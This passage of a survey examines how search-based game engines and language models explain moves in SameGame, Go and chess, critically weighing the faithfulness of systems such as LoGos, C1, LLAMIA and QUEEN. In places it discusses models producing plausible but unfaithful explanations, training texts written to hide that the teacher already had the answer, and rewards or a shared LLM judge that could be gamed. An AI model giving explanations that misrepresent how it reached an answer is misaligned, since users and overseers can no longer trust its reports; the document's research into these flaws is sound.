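In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked 22 people to rate explanations of recommended moves in SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of blocks of the same colour. Some explanations used search statistics, for example that the move had the highest maximum score, 1481. Others used features of the board, such as the size of the groups the move would create. On a scale from 1 to 5, the explanations using board features averaged 3.79 for usefulness, compared with 2.47 for those using statistics. Each type of explanation came with a different board, so the boards may account for part of the gap.

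The raters preferred the reasons that matched the search's comparisons less closely. Group size may still have had some influence, because the program's simulations favour building large groups, but the program chose the move based on the scores.

Sironi and colleagues also wrote one deceptive explanation, which gave the recommended move's disadvantages as reasons to play it and another move's advantages as reasons to reject it. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, higher than any of the three types of explanation that used only statistics. They suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking it.

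### Sentences from search statistics in Ludii

Ludii is a software system that contains more than 1,400 games. An explainer that has to work for all of them cannot rely on ideas like king safety. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, get additional material from optional extensions of the search, which keep statistics of their own:

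| Extension | What it records | What it can add to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score bounds | the worst and best results still possible after a move | the move is a proven win or loss |
| MAST | a move's average result wherever it occurs in the simulations | the move is good or bad in general |
| NST | the average result of short sequences of moves | the move is a good reply to the last one |
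| GRAVE | a move's average result when it occurs anywhere later in a line | this average drew the search towards the move |

The explainer works in four steps:

1. Run the search with the chosen extensions.
2. Convert each move's average score *s*, from −1 to 1, into a winning probability of (*s* + 1)/2, and sort the moves into classes from "decisive advantage" to "decisive disadvantage".
3. Use rules to pick the most informative facts, such as a proven result or a statistic that contradicts the choice.
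4. Insert these facts into sentence templates.

Kowalski and colleagues present six example positions but no user study or measurements. The score bounds give the best results. In one Breakthrough position, the selected move has an average score of 0.46, or a winning probability of about 73%. But the bounds from the search prove that the move wins by force, and the explainer correctly reports a proven win in two turns.

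An example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five pieces in a row, is much less successful. The generated text describes the position as balanced, with a winning probability of 54.91%, but also describes 89 of the 221 available moves as a "highly likely win". The selected move, K12, received 1,111 of the 4,671 simulations, leaving an average of about 16 for each other move. One alternative, M14, has a winning probability of 100%, almost certainly because the search tried it only a few times and happened to win. All the numbers come from the tree, but a player reading the text would conclude that the program had passed up dozens of winning moves.

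The explainer then attributes the choice of K12 to its GRAVE average, which is 2.94% better than M14's. This may be right, because GRAVE influences which moves the search tries. The researchers would have to rerun the search without GRAVE to find out whether it decided the choice.

Two statistics that agree are not always independent evidence either. In another Breakthrough position, the selected move has a winning probability of 87% in the tree, from 5,146 simulations, and 86% as a reply to the opponent's last move, from 5,411 simulations. Since the opponent has just made that move, the two figures probably come mostly from the same simulations.

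### Questions translated into temporal logic

A second group of systems answers users' questions instead of selecting facts by itself. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents one built for a paratransit service. The service's planner assigns each passenger to one of several shared vehicles, using Monte Carlo tree search to simulate future requests.

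Computation tree logic describes what happens along the branches of a tree. *A* means "on every branch" and *E* "on at least one branch", while *X* means "in the next state", *F* "at some later point" and *G* "at every point". To answer whether a passenger will arrive on time, the program checks

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

where *t*<sub>est</sub> is the estimated drop-off time, *t_d* the requested time and *t_a* the permitted delay. A single late arrival anywhere in the tree makes the formula false, so the program also records how many states violate it and by how much. In one sample answer, the planner has simulated about 150 possible futures, and the vehicle is late about 10% of the time, by 23 minutes on average.

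The wording of such answers can go beyond the evidence. One template presents the share of violations in the search tree as a "chance" of delay. Monte Carlo tree search mostly explores promising choices, so the share of late arrivals in its tree depends on where it searched and may differ from the probability that the passenger will be late.

In a study with five scenarios, 82 participants rated these answers above a map and above a drawing of the search tree on all four criteria, including understandability and completeness. Participants rated their own understanding, and the researchers did not test it.

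An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, added language models so that users could ask questions in their own words:

1. A language model decides whether the question concerns a particular decision or general background. It assigns questions about decisions to one of 26 types.
2. A language model translates the question into variables and logic, following sample translations for that type.
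3. Ordinary code evaluates the result on the tree. It may read a value from one node, average over several nodes, or compare two branches.
4. A language model writes the answer from the question, the variables and the result.

For background questions, the system instead retrieves passages from a text of about 3,000 words on the service and the algorithm.

The researchers wrote 620 questions, each with a reference answer, and ran each one three times. They used FactCC, a trained model that checks whether one text is factually consistent with another, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. These are the results for a single attempt:

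| System | FactCC | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 with logic | 67.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT with logic | 72.1% | 88.5% |

The improvement is large, but the paper does not state whether the plain language models received the search tree. If they did not, much of the improvement may come from the data rather than the logic, and a fairer comparison would give them the same node values. Like BLEU, both measures compare texts without checking the tree directly. A later version of the system, *LogiEx* (2026), can also run new searches to answer "what if" questions, and practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives.

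Chess would need different formulas because the opponent chooses half the moves. "B loses a pawn by force" means that Black has a reply after which every White move leaves White a pawn down. From the position after B, with only those two plies, this is

$$EX\,AX\,(\text{White is a pawn down})$$

A program could check this formula on a saved chess tree, but "every White move" would cover only the moves in the tree. If the search had skipped White's only good defence, a wrong explanation would pass the check.

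### A language model that reads the tree

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) object that experts must redesign the question types and formulas for each new task. Their system has a language model, Llama 3.3, work directly from the recorded search. They tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice and tries to avoid holes.

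The system saves the search tree at every decision, including the visits, average values and possible outcomes for each node. When a user asks a question, the language model extracts the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns. A separate check then determines whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer. If it does not, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node, and the language model writes an answer from the resulting statistics. The check currently relies on hand-written rules and a person, but Lu and colleagues plan to try a language model instead.

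They evaluated the system on 21 questions:

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| State | 20 of 21 |
| Action | 15 of 21 |
| Path | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree holds enough evidence | 21 of 21 |

The rules, not the language model, achieved the perfect score in the last row. The model most often errs by misidentifying the action, which is serious because the system would then retrieve real statistics for the wrong move.

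Lu and colleagues also checked whether the answers mentioned the agent's decision, the risks and the action the user had asked about, and 15 of the 21 answers mentioned all of them. But a keyword check doesn't test whether a risk is reported correctly. In their sample answer, the agent goes left because that action has the best average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. The answer gives the risk of going left as 58.4%, but gives the risk of going down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. If the first figure were right, going down would be much safer, and the claim that the agent chose the less risky option would be false.

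### What a saved tree can and cannot explain

If the program copies values from the search tree and the language model repeats them accurately, the visit counts, scores and lines in the explanation match the engine's output, and anyone with the saved tree can check them. This is a considerable improvement on commentary models that made up a line to support a verdict.

It is harder to determine which of the thousands of nodes mattered. In the invented tree, B's average is 0.28 once nine in ten of its simulations go through r, and would be 1.0 without them. No other reply could change the average nearly as much, so an explainer can identify r by arithmetic. Real trees are rarely so clear, because many replies may each lower the average a little. An explainer must then choose a few of them, and its selection rule affects the explanation as much as the search does. Different runs of the same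 search can also build different trees, as Baier and Kaisers point out, so a line that looks decisive in one run may hardly appear in another.

The final tree also omits the order of events. Baier and Kaisers note that the search can rarely try a move for a long time because another move got better results by chance in its first few simulations. If that happened to B, its low visit count would be due to chance early in the search, but a tree saved at the end contains only totals. The program would have to save the tree repeatedly during the search to show when the leading move changed.

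The tree also doesn't explain the values at its leaves. This is less of a problem in the paratransit system, because the planner's reward is a weighted sum of named terms for completed trips and punctuality. When An and colleagues' program explains that a vehicle was better because it served more passengers on time, it cites quantities that the planner used, much as the Crafty tutor did. In Connect Four, a simulation that continues to the end of the game shows who won and where. With AlphaZero or KataGo, whose leaf values come from a network, a saved tree could show that r lowered B's value, but not why the network rated the position after r poorly. Baier and Kaisers therefore wanted explanations of search and of neural networks to be combined.

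### Searching again after the decision

When the tree contains too little about a move, several of these systems search further. This can make an explanation more correct about the position but less faithful to how the engine chose its move. Suppose the network's policy gave move B a low probability, so the original search spent only 20 of its 10,000 simulations on B, and none of them reached the refuting reply r. A student asks why the engine rejected B, and 1,000 more simulations find r. These simulations support the claim that B is bad because of r, but not the claim that the engine rejected B because of r, since the engine made its choice before the search had reached r. The network may have recognized the threat without searching, but the new simulations cannot establish that.

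The new search may even favour the student's move. Baier and Kaisers warn against hindsight bias in that case, because the original choice may still have been reasonable given the time available.

An explainer can avoid the confusion by separating the original search from the later one. The 2024 paratransit system comes close to this. In one sample answer, it cites 74 new situations that it "hadn't considered before", and the alternative vehicle would arrive about 33 minutes early in 84% of them. Lu and colleagues' system extends the existing tree instead, so unless it marks the added simulations, a reader cannot tell which visits came before the decision. They did not evaluate this part of the system separately. An accurate answer about B would be that the engine gave the move 20 simulations because its policy rated the move unlikely, and that a later search found r.

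## Go commentary and language models that play Go, 2022 to 2026

A saved search tree can show that one reply lowered a move's score, but a commentator still has to explain what the reply achieves. In chess this is often easy to put into words, for example "it wins a pawn". It is harder in Go because stones have no fixed value. Players take turns placing identical stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so giving up several stones can be right if it gains more elsewhere. Go also has more legal moves per position and longer games. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) give averages of about 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess, which makes roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^124 of chess.

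KataGo fills part of the gap by estimating the score and who will own each point. According to *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), the score is useful because, in engines that estimate only a win rate, that rate swings sharply when the game is close. A comment that a move "lost 20% of the winning chances" may then describe the loss of very little territory. But a player who asks why the move was bad wants an explanation in terms of the stones, which Go players describe with a large vocabulary of their own.

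### Atari, sente and thickness

Ma and colleagues count more than 600 Go terms. Some, such as atari, describe a local pattern that anyone can check. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, and a stone or connected group with no liberties is captured and removed from the board. An atari is a move that leaves an enemy stone or group with one liberty. For example, a lone white stone on D4 with black stones on C4 and D5 has two liberties, D3 and E4. If Black plays E4, only D3 is left, and Black threatens to capture by playing there. If the black stone on D5 were on D6 instead, E4 would leave White with two liberties and would not be an atari.

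Whether a move is sente depends on the rest of the board. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it locally, because ignoring it would lose too many points. Suppose the atari on E4 threatens a white stone worth 6 points, and the biggest move elsewhere is worth 20. White takes the 20 points and lets the stone go, so the atari is not sente. If the stone belonged to a group worth 30 points, White would have to save it, and Black could then take the 20 points. Even if nothing near it changes, the 6-point atari becomes sente once either player has made the 20-point move and no other move is worth more than 4.

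Thickness, the strength of a group of stones, is even harder to define precisely. An unbroken line of black stones from F3 to F8 that White cannot capture surrounds few points, but any white stone that enters the area to its right will come under attack, and Black can gain territory while chasing it. If White already has a strong group there, the line is worth much less. Its value comes from fights that may never happen. KataGo's ownership map would probably show Black as slightly more likely to own each of many points, without linking those points to the line.

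### Predicting commentators' words from a network

In chess, Kim and colleagues could train their concept probes on labels from Stockfish 8's hand-written terms. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, wrote rules for four Go patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls) but did not attempt any for vaguer ideas such as sente. Instead they used the words of human commentators as labels. (Press and Golubev's discovered motifs, which cover Go as well as chess, are another possible source.)

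They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service on which volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. For each comment, they recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms it contained. They then trained probes to predict these terms from each layer of two networks, and from the board. One network had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at a solid amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by playing against itself and was much stronger.

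The score for each term is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment uses the term above a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. These are some of the results:

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
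| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Thickness | strength of a group | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were clearly easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design. The four patterns with rules scored far higher, averaging 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the commentators' terms. Probes predicted the patterns best from early layers and the terms best from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the networks develop high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments.

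The comparison with the untrained network is the best evidence for this. Training made the words more predictable, although the networks were never shown any words, so they do seem to have learned something that overlaps with players' concepts. The extent of the overlap is less clear. One of the ordinary control words, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, about as well as "joseki". The networks can hardly have a concept of "opponents", so the probe must have picked up something that correlates with the word. The same may be true of "pincer", "joseki" and "fuseki" (the opening). Commentators use these words mostly early in the game, so a probe could predict them well by detecting that the board is nearly empty.

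The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97, but this is not strong evidence that different kinds of training lead to the same concepts, because both sets of probes had to predict the same comments. Some words are easy to predict from any representation of the board, and others, such as "up", are hard because they also have everyday meanings. That alone would produce a high correlation. The self-play network's advantage on a few terms is also difficult to interpret because, as the researchers point out, the two networks receive different inputs as well as different training. For instance, only the imitation network receives the number of liberties directly, yet its probe for "atari" was the weaker one.

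These results don't explain why either network chooses a move. The labels record only what reviewers mentioned, and reviewers often leave out an atari because both players can see it, or discuss one that never happened. Most of the moves they discuss were played by amateurs, not by these networks. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that the networks use the information to choose moves. The probe for "sente", at 0.66, would also be a poor basis for commentary because it ranks the wrong position higher about a third of the time. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a model to encode KataGo's win rate in its internal states for Go commentary, but they warn that such encoding does not make text faithful.

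### LoGos, a language model that plays and explains

Ma and colleagues trained a general language model, which they call LoGos, to write out its reasoning and then choose the move itself. The reasoning and the move therefore come from the same program, as in Parfenova's chess study.

General models knew little about Go, and written commentary is scarce, so most of the training data came from KataGo. The researchers sampled 10 million positions from over 5 million games by professionals and top amateurs. KataGo supplied up to ten candidate moves for each position, with a continuation and figures for each. A program then turned this output into text with a four-part template. In one example the parts are:

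1. **Player:** Black has just played J7, so White is next.
2. **Candidates:** C10 leads to a certain sequence of moves and a win rate of 52.4%. D10 leads to 51.8% and C9 to 51.5%, each with its own sequence.
3. **Summary:** C10 is best because its win rate is the highest.
4. **Answer:** White, C10, 52.4%.

Up to this point the text is faithful to KataGo's output, though it doesn't include the kind of reason a player would give. But the summary in this example also includes the claim that C10 "effectively controls the left side of the board". That claim doesn't appear in the moves, sequences or win rates, so even the training text mixes the engine's output with an explanation from somewhere else.

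The researchers added 100,000 human comments on Go positions and a large amount of step-by-step reasoning about mathematics, code and other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the mixture. The models then wrote about Go positions in the style of the general reasoning data but still chose many poor moves.

Reinforcement learning improved the choices. For each position the model wrote 16 answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. If *w* is KataGo's win rate for the chosen move, *ŵ* the model's own estimate and *w\** the win rate of the best move, the reward simplifies to

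$$r = c - 0.1\,g(|\hat{w} - w|) - 0.2\,g(w^* - w), \qquad g(x) = \frac{10x}{1 + 10x}$$

The constant *c* is 1 for KataGo's first choice, 0.8 for its second or third and 0.6 for the rest of the top ten. Any other move earns 0.1 if the answer has the right format, and an answer in the wrong format earns nothing. If KataGo's best move has a win rate of 0.52, an answer with that move and an estimate of 0.50 earns 0.98. An answer with the second-best move, which has a win rate of 0.50, and an exact estimate earns 0.77. The formula doesn't score the explanation, so an answer full of false statements about the board earns as much as an accurate one with the same move and estimate.

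### Playing strength

To measure strength, Ma and colleagues had programs choose moves in 1,000 positions and counted a choice as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates:

| Program | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested | 34.3% |
| KataGo network imitating beginners | 67.4% |
| KataGo network imitating top amateurs and professionals | 87.8% |
| LoGos, 7 billion parameters | 88.1% |
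| LoGos, 32 billion parameters | 88.6% |

The test is lenient, since even the program that imitates a beginner passes two-thirds of the time. But the programs' scores correlated at 0.92 with their ratings from games against each other, so the test seems to measure playing strength. The researchers describe LoGos as comparable to human professionals.

When the researchers trained the smaller model to state the move directly, without the template, it reached less than 50% after reinforcement learning. This suggests that writing out candidates and continuations helps the model choose a move, but it doesn't show that the verbal reasons help, because the template also contains moves and win rates.

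At first, LoGos received the game only as a list of moves, and it chose worse moves as the list grew. In one game against the Go program Golaxy, it led for 160 moves and then lost over the next 40. Its explanation for one mistake was that it needed to answer Black's challenge at H8, but the best move was far away at H16. Ma and colleagues believe, but did not test, that LoGos had learned to answer attacks locally, a common pattern in its training data. If they are right, the explanation was bad Go advice but accurately described how the model chose its move. Giving the model a grid of the current board, as Zheng and colleagues also do in their Go benchmark, largely removed the decline in long games.

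### Good moves with doubtful explanations

Amateur players judged a sample of LoGos's answers. They rated the explanation separately from the move, and could call it ambiguous if they found it difficult to assess:

| Explanation | Correct move | Incorrect move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

LoGos chose a correct move in 218 of 226 cases, but the players accepted the explanation for only 121 of those moves. A correct move is therefore weak evidence that its explanation is right. The eight incorrect moves are too few to show whether explanations get worse when the move is bad. The players might have rejected some human comments too, since annotators in Jhamtani and colleagues' chess study rejected about 30% of the human comments.

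Ma and colleagues print several of the doubtful explanations. In one, LoGos correctly recommends D17 but calls it a star point, one of the marked points on the board. The star point is next to it, at D16. In another, LoGos describes F17 as a knight's move from a stone on D17, but the two points are in the same row with one space between them, which players call a one-space jump. Neither error affects the move.

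A recommendation of O4 is a less clear-cut case. LoGos wrote that the move neutralizes Black's attack and gives White a solid base. A player would explain that it cuts Black's connection in the lower right and punishes Black for playing too aggressively. The researchers consider LoGos's explanation far from wrong but not very informative. They make the same criticism of the phrase "establishing strong positional influence", which would fit many opening moves.

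Even an answer that the LoGos paper presents as a success contains a doubtful statement. Black has played one stone, at Q16, and LoGos compares three replies. It describes a white move at D16 as attaching, which means playing directly next to an enemy stone, but the only black stone is twelve columns away. This may be a translation error, since LoGos wrote in Chinese. LoGos also gives all three replies a win rate of 52.3% "according to AI analysis", but no engine was analysing the game. It generated these figures in the style of its training text, and since they are equal, they can't be why it chose D4.

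The researchers find such errors unsurprising because the reward ignores terminology. They write that rewarding correct terminology would be difficult, because no current language model understands Go terms on the board well enough to judge their use. This is a good argument when the term is sente or thickness, which depend on what might happen later. It is weaker for the errors they print, since a few lines of code could check whether D17 is a star point or how far F17 is from D17. A partial reward of this kind would make explanations more correct, but it could also teach the model to stick to safe remarks about coordinates.

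### Testing atari and sente separately

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, used ordinary code in this way to test a version of LoGos on positions where the right answer is known. They generated the positions from professional game records, and KataGo evaluated each candidate move with 1,000 playouts. There are three types of position:

- **X:** move A is an atari that the opponent has to answer. It is about as good as B, an important move elsewhere.
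- **Y:** one stone is in a different place, which gives the threatened group another liberty. A is no longer an atari, and B is much better.
- **Z:** A is an atari, but the opponent gains more by playing elsewhere than by saving the stones. B is again much better.

The test contains 1,000 pairs of X and Y and 500 separate Z positions. KataGo's average win rates show how much depends on the difference:

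| Position | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| Y | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| Z | 3.8% | 47.9% |

Chen and colleagues trained the smaller LoGos further on 9,398 moves from Tomlin and colleagues' annotated games. Code labelled each move with one of five terms, and KataGo supplied the win rate. The new model receives a position and a candidate move, and writes a term, a win rate and a short comment. It no longer reasons at length before it answers, so the results may not apply to the original LoGos.

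The model gave A the right label in both X and Y for only 14.6% of the pairs. It labeled A an atari in both positions for 58.1%, in neither for 25.8%, and gave the wrong label in both for 1.5%. When its label changed between the two positions, it usually changed in the right direction, so the model has some sensitivity to the extra liberty, but not nearly enough. It did worse with larger groups, recognizing 69.8% of ataris against two stones and 58.0% of those against five or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have difficulty identifying a large group and keeping track of its liberties.

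The model's win rates for different moves were harder to compare because they tended to be close to 0 or 100%. The researchers therefore counted the model as preferring one move only when it put that move above 50% and the other below. About 9% of the comparisons between A and B met this condition. Of these, the model correctly preferred B in only 19.5% of cases in Y, and in 46.7% in Z. It did much better when the alternative was a plainly bad move, which it ranked below A or B about nine times in ten or more.

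### Does knowing the term help?

If a model evaluated moves better when it used terms correctly, that would be a reason to train it on terminology. Chen and colleagues report how often the model preferred A after calling it an atari and after giving it another label. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Position | Label for A | Label correct? | Preferred A | Preferred B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
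| Y | atari | no | 59 | 6 |
| Y | other | yes | 11 | 11 |
| Z | atari | yes | 19 | 7 |
| Z | other | no | 5 | 14 |

B is the better move in every row. The model did better when its label was correct in Y, but when its label was wrong in Z. A tendency to favour whatever it calls an atari would explain both results. Recognizing the term does not help if the model treats every atari as a strong move, and in Z it appears to do harm. The counts are small, particularly for Z, and come from a single model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

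Chen and colleagues note that they found an association and did not test its cause. The model writes the term before the win rate, so the word "atari" may push the estimate up. Or a group that is short of liberties may lead the model both to write "atari" and to give the move a higher win rate. If the word influences the estimate, an explanation that cites the atari would be faithful to the model's preference, even in Y, where there is no atari.

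The researchers suggest combining language models with explicit board calculations and search, which could supply accurate facts about the position. Their method for building the test shows how this might work. Code can identify an atari by counting liberties. To find ataris that are not sente, they had KataGo compare the opponent's best reply with the move that saves the stones, and kept positions in which saving them was at least four points worse. An explainer could make the same comparison before it calls a move sente. As with any search run after the decision, the statement would be as accurate as KataGo's evaluation but might not reflect why the engine chose the move.

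## Chess models trained to choose a move and explain it, 2026

LoGos chose good Go moves far more reliably than it explained them. Three chess systems from 2026 also combine a language model with an engine's knowledge: C1 in March, LLAMIA in September and QUEEN in October. C1 and QUEEN explain their own moves, while LLAMIA mostly explains moves played by people. C1 was trained on written versions of Stockfish's lines. The other two use the activations of a Leela network directly, rather than first reducing them to named concepts as Kim and colleagues did.

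### C1: engine lines rewritten as discoveries

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, wanted a small language model to solve chess puzzles, which are positions with a single best move. Little written chess analysis spells out every step of the reasoning, so they produced their own training texts:

1. Stockfish searches the puzzle to a depth of 24 and returns its principal variation.
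2. A larger language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the teacher. It receives the position, the solution, Stockfish's line, the opponent's last move, and the puzzle's difficulty and themes, such as "fork".
3. The teacher writes four to ten sentences that arrive at the solution as if it were still unknown. The prompt forbids any mention of having received the answer.
4. A model with 4 billion parameters trains on about 39,600 of these texts. It sees the position and the legal moves but none of the hints.
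5. Reinforcement learning on about 39,600 other puzzles rewards the model when its final move matches Stockfish's, whatever the explanation says.

The resulting model, C1, solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, up from 40.9% before reinforcement learning. The teacher solved 40.8% without help. GPT-5 solved 76.7%, but its answers averaged about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 178 for C1.

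Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as faithful because the training texts follow lines that Stockfish has checked, and because the researchers treat the accuracy of the first move as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning.

The first reason depends on the researchers' view that the principal variation represents Stockfish's reasoning process, but in the invented tree that line leaves out r, which decided the choice. They tried giving the teacher several lines, which in this example would have included B and r. In a small training run, accuracy fell from about 20% to 17.6%, so they kept the single line. A drop of that size on 900 puzzles could be due to chance.

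The second reason is no stronger, as the example of LoGos shows.

The training texts also misrepresent how the teacher reached its answer, since they describe a search for a move it already had. C1 has no answer in advance, so the sentences it writes could influence its choice. In the small run, accuracy fell to 16.3% when the texts weren't written as if the teacher were discovering the move. Texts written as discoveries therefore probably teach a model more about finding moves, but this doesn't establish that C1 plays a move for the reasons it writes down.

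Reinforcement learning raised C1's score from 51% to 65% on the easiest level of puzzles but lowered it from 26% to 22% on the hardest. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning fails to capture the logic of hard puzzles, but they do not report checking the texts. The drop on the hardest level may be due to chance, since each level had only 100 puzzles.

C1 did badly when another team tested it. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) compared it with their own model, QUEEN. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.

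| Test of C1 | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move in 900 puzzles | Tang and colleagues | 48.1% |
| Avoids a mistake on the first move of 1,000 puzzles | Bhaskar and colleagues | 43.2% |
| Avoids a mistake in 1,000 positions from human games | Bhaskar and colleagues | 38.8% |
| Plays 32 games against engines | Bhaskar and colleagues | lost all 32 |

The two puzzle results are fairly close, although the second test uses different puzzles and accepts more moves. The result on ordinary positions is much more damaging, because most of them offer several acceptable moves. C1 trained only on puzzles, which always have a solution to find, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a general chess model would also have to handle positions with several reasonable moves. The lost games are less informative, since even the weakest opponent was rated about 1980.

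### LLAMIA and verbalization debt

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* that text is a poor way to pass on an engine's information. An engine can output its best moves and their scores, but its network also represents much that this summary leaves out. Their system, LLAMIA, gives a language model access to some of this information.

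The language model can query Leela's network about the current position or the position after a possible move. It receives a short text with Leela's top moves, their evaluations and the expected continuations. A small translation network also converts 1,024 of Leela's activations into 32 inputs that the language model processes alongside ordinary words. Leela's network stays fixed throughout. The translation network first trains on 5 million positions, then trains together with the language model through reinforcement learning.

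To measure the benefit, the researchers trained a second version in the same way but gave it only the text. They call the difference in performance the verbalization debt. These are the results for the versions with 14 billion parameters:

| Task | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the move a human player made | 45% | 53% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
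| Rank puzzles by how interesting people find them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a player's move (BLEU-2) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game (judge's score, 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Some figures differ between the paper's tables (the score for explaining moves is 50.3 in one), so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The gaps are all in the same direction, and larger language models did not close them.

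The experiment measures the performance lost by using one particular summary, although the term "debt" suggests a fixed loss from using words at all. A program could also report which pieces are under attack, or how the opponent would refute the obvious alternatives. Harini and colleagues tested commentary that put the engine's statistics into templates, and it did poorly, but those templates contained much the same information as the original summary. The debt also measures performance rather than faithfulness. LLAMIA may use information from Leela that has no name, and a reader can't tell which words in its commentary reflect that information.

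LLAMIA's commentary seems to draw on what the activations from Leela's network represent about the position. When the researchers retrained LLAMIA with 8 of the 32 inputs taken from unrelated positions, its commentary score fell from 0.75 to 0.63. Even so, the commentary isn't an account of Leela's choices, since people chose most of the moves it explains.

LLAMIA's method of querying Leela may be as useful as the activations. In about 40% of its commentary runs, it tried a hypothetical move, queried Leela about the resulting position and compared the two positions. If a player chose B in the invented tree, a query about the position after B could reveal r. The text-only version had the same tool but mostly learned to repeat the engine's first recommendation.

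### One judge as reward and score

LLAMIA's commentary score comes from GPT-4o, which rates each passage for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, the same four qualities that GCC-Eval rates. GPT-4o is given Leela's lines and the human commentary, so it may detect some errors, but its instructions don't include a separate rating for accuracy.

Harini and colleagues also used this score as the reward during reinforcement learning, so LLAMIA was trained to produce text that GPT-4o rates highly and then evaluated with GPT-4o's ratings. If GPT-4o overrates confident talk of long-term plans, training will encourage such talk and the final score will count it as an improvement.

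The shared judge can't explain the whole gap between LLAMIA and the text-only version, because LLAMIA already led by 0.58 to 0.32 before reinforcement learning, when neither version had trained on the judge's ratings. Reinforcement learning then added 0.17 to LLAMIA's score and 0.08 to the text-only version's. These later gains might reflect the judge's biases, although word overlap with the human commentary also rose.

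Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared commentary from LLAMIA and the text-only version on 15 positions, and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave LLAMIA 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, compared with 3.2 and 2.5 for the text-only version. The 1.1-point gap in accuracy is large, although the researchers describe the two versions as comparable in factual accuracy and say they differ mainly in insight. Some of LLAMIA's apparent insight may come from making fewer mistakes.

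The players also estimated who was winning after reading each commentary. In complex positions, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's scores at 0.69 after they read LLAMIA's commentary, 0.28 after the text-only version and 0.15 with no commentary. Only five positions were complex, so these correlations are very imprecise. A correct statement of who is winning would also improve readers' estimates, even if every reason given for it were false.

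### How QUEEN reads Leela's network

Unlike LLAMIA, QUEEN both chooses its own moves in full games and explains them. Bhaskar and colleagues connected SmolLM3, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to a Leela network with 240 million. The Leela network produces a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and the language model has access to all of them when it generates each word.

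It does this through cross-attention, which lets one network take information from another. The researchers inserted 16 cross-attention blocks between the layers of the language model. The early blocks read from Leela's early layers and the later blocks from its later ones. Simplified to a single set of weights, each block changes the language model's current state *h* to

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{64} a_s v_s$$

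where *v_s* is the information from square *s*, and the weight *a_s* depends on how well that square matches what the language model is looking for. The weights add up to 1. The number *α* starts at zero, so the block has no effect at first and gains influence only as training finds it useful. When the model is about to write where a bishop stands, for instance, it could give most of the weight to the bishop's square.

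At this stage the language model knows little chess and has never seen Leela's activations. The researchers therefore trained the new blocks on questions whose answers ordinary code can work out, in four stages:

| Stage | Sample question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
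| A later board | After this bishop move, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Moves on a later board | After this pawn move, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

The later boards are up to eight moves away. Each stage also repeats some earlier questions so the model does not forget them. Both original networks stay frozen, and training changes only the connecting blocks and new word-like symbols for the squares and pieces.

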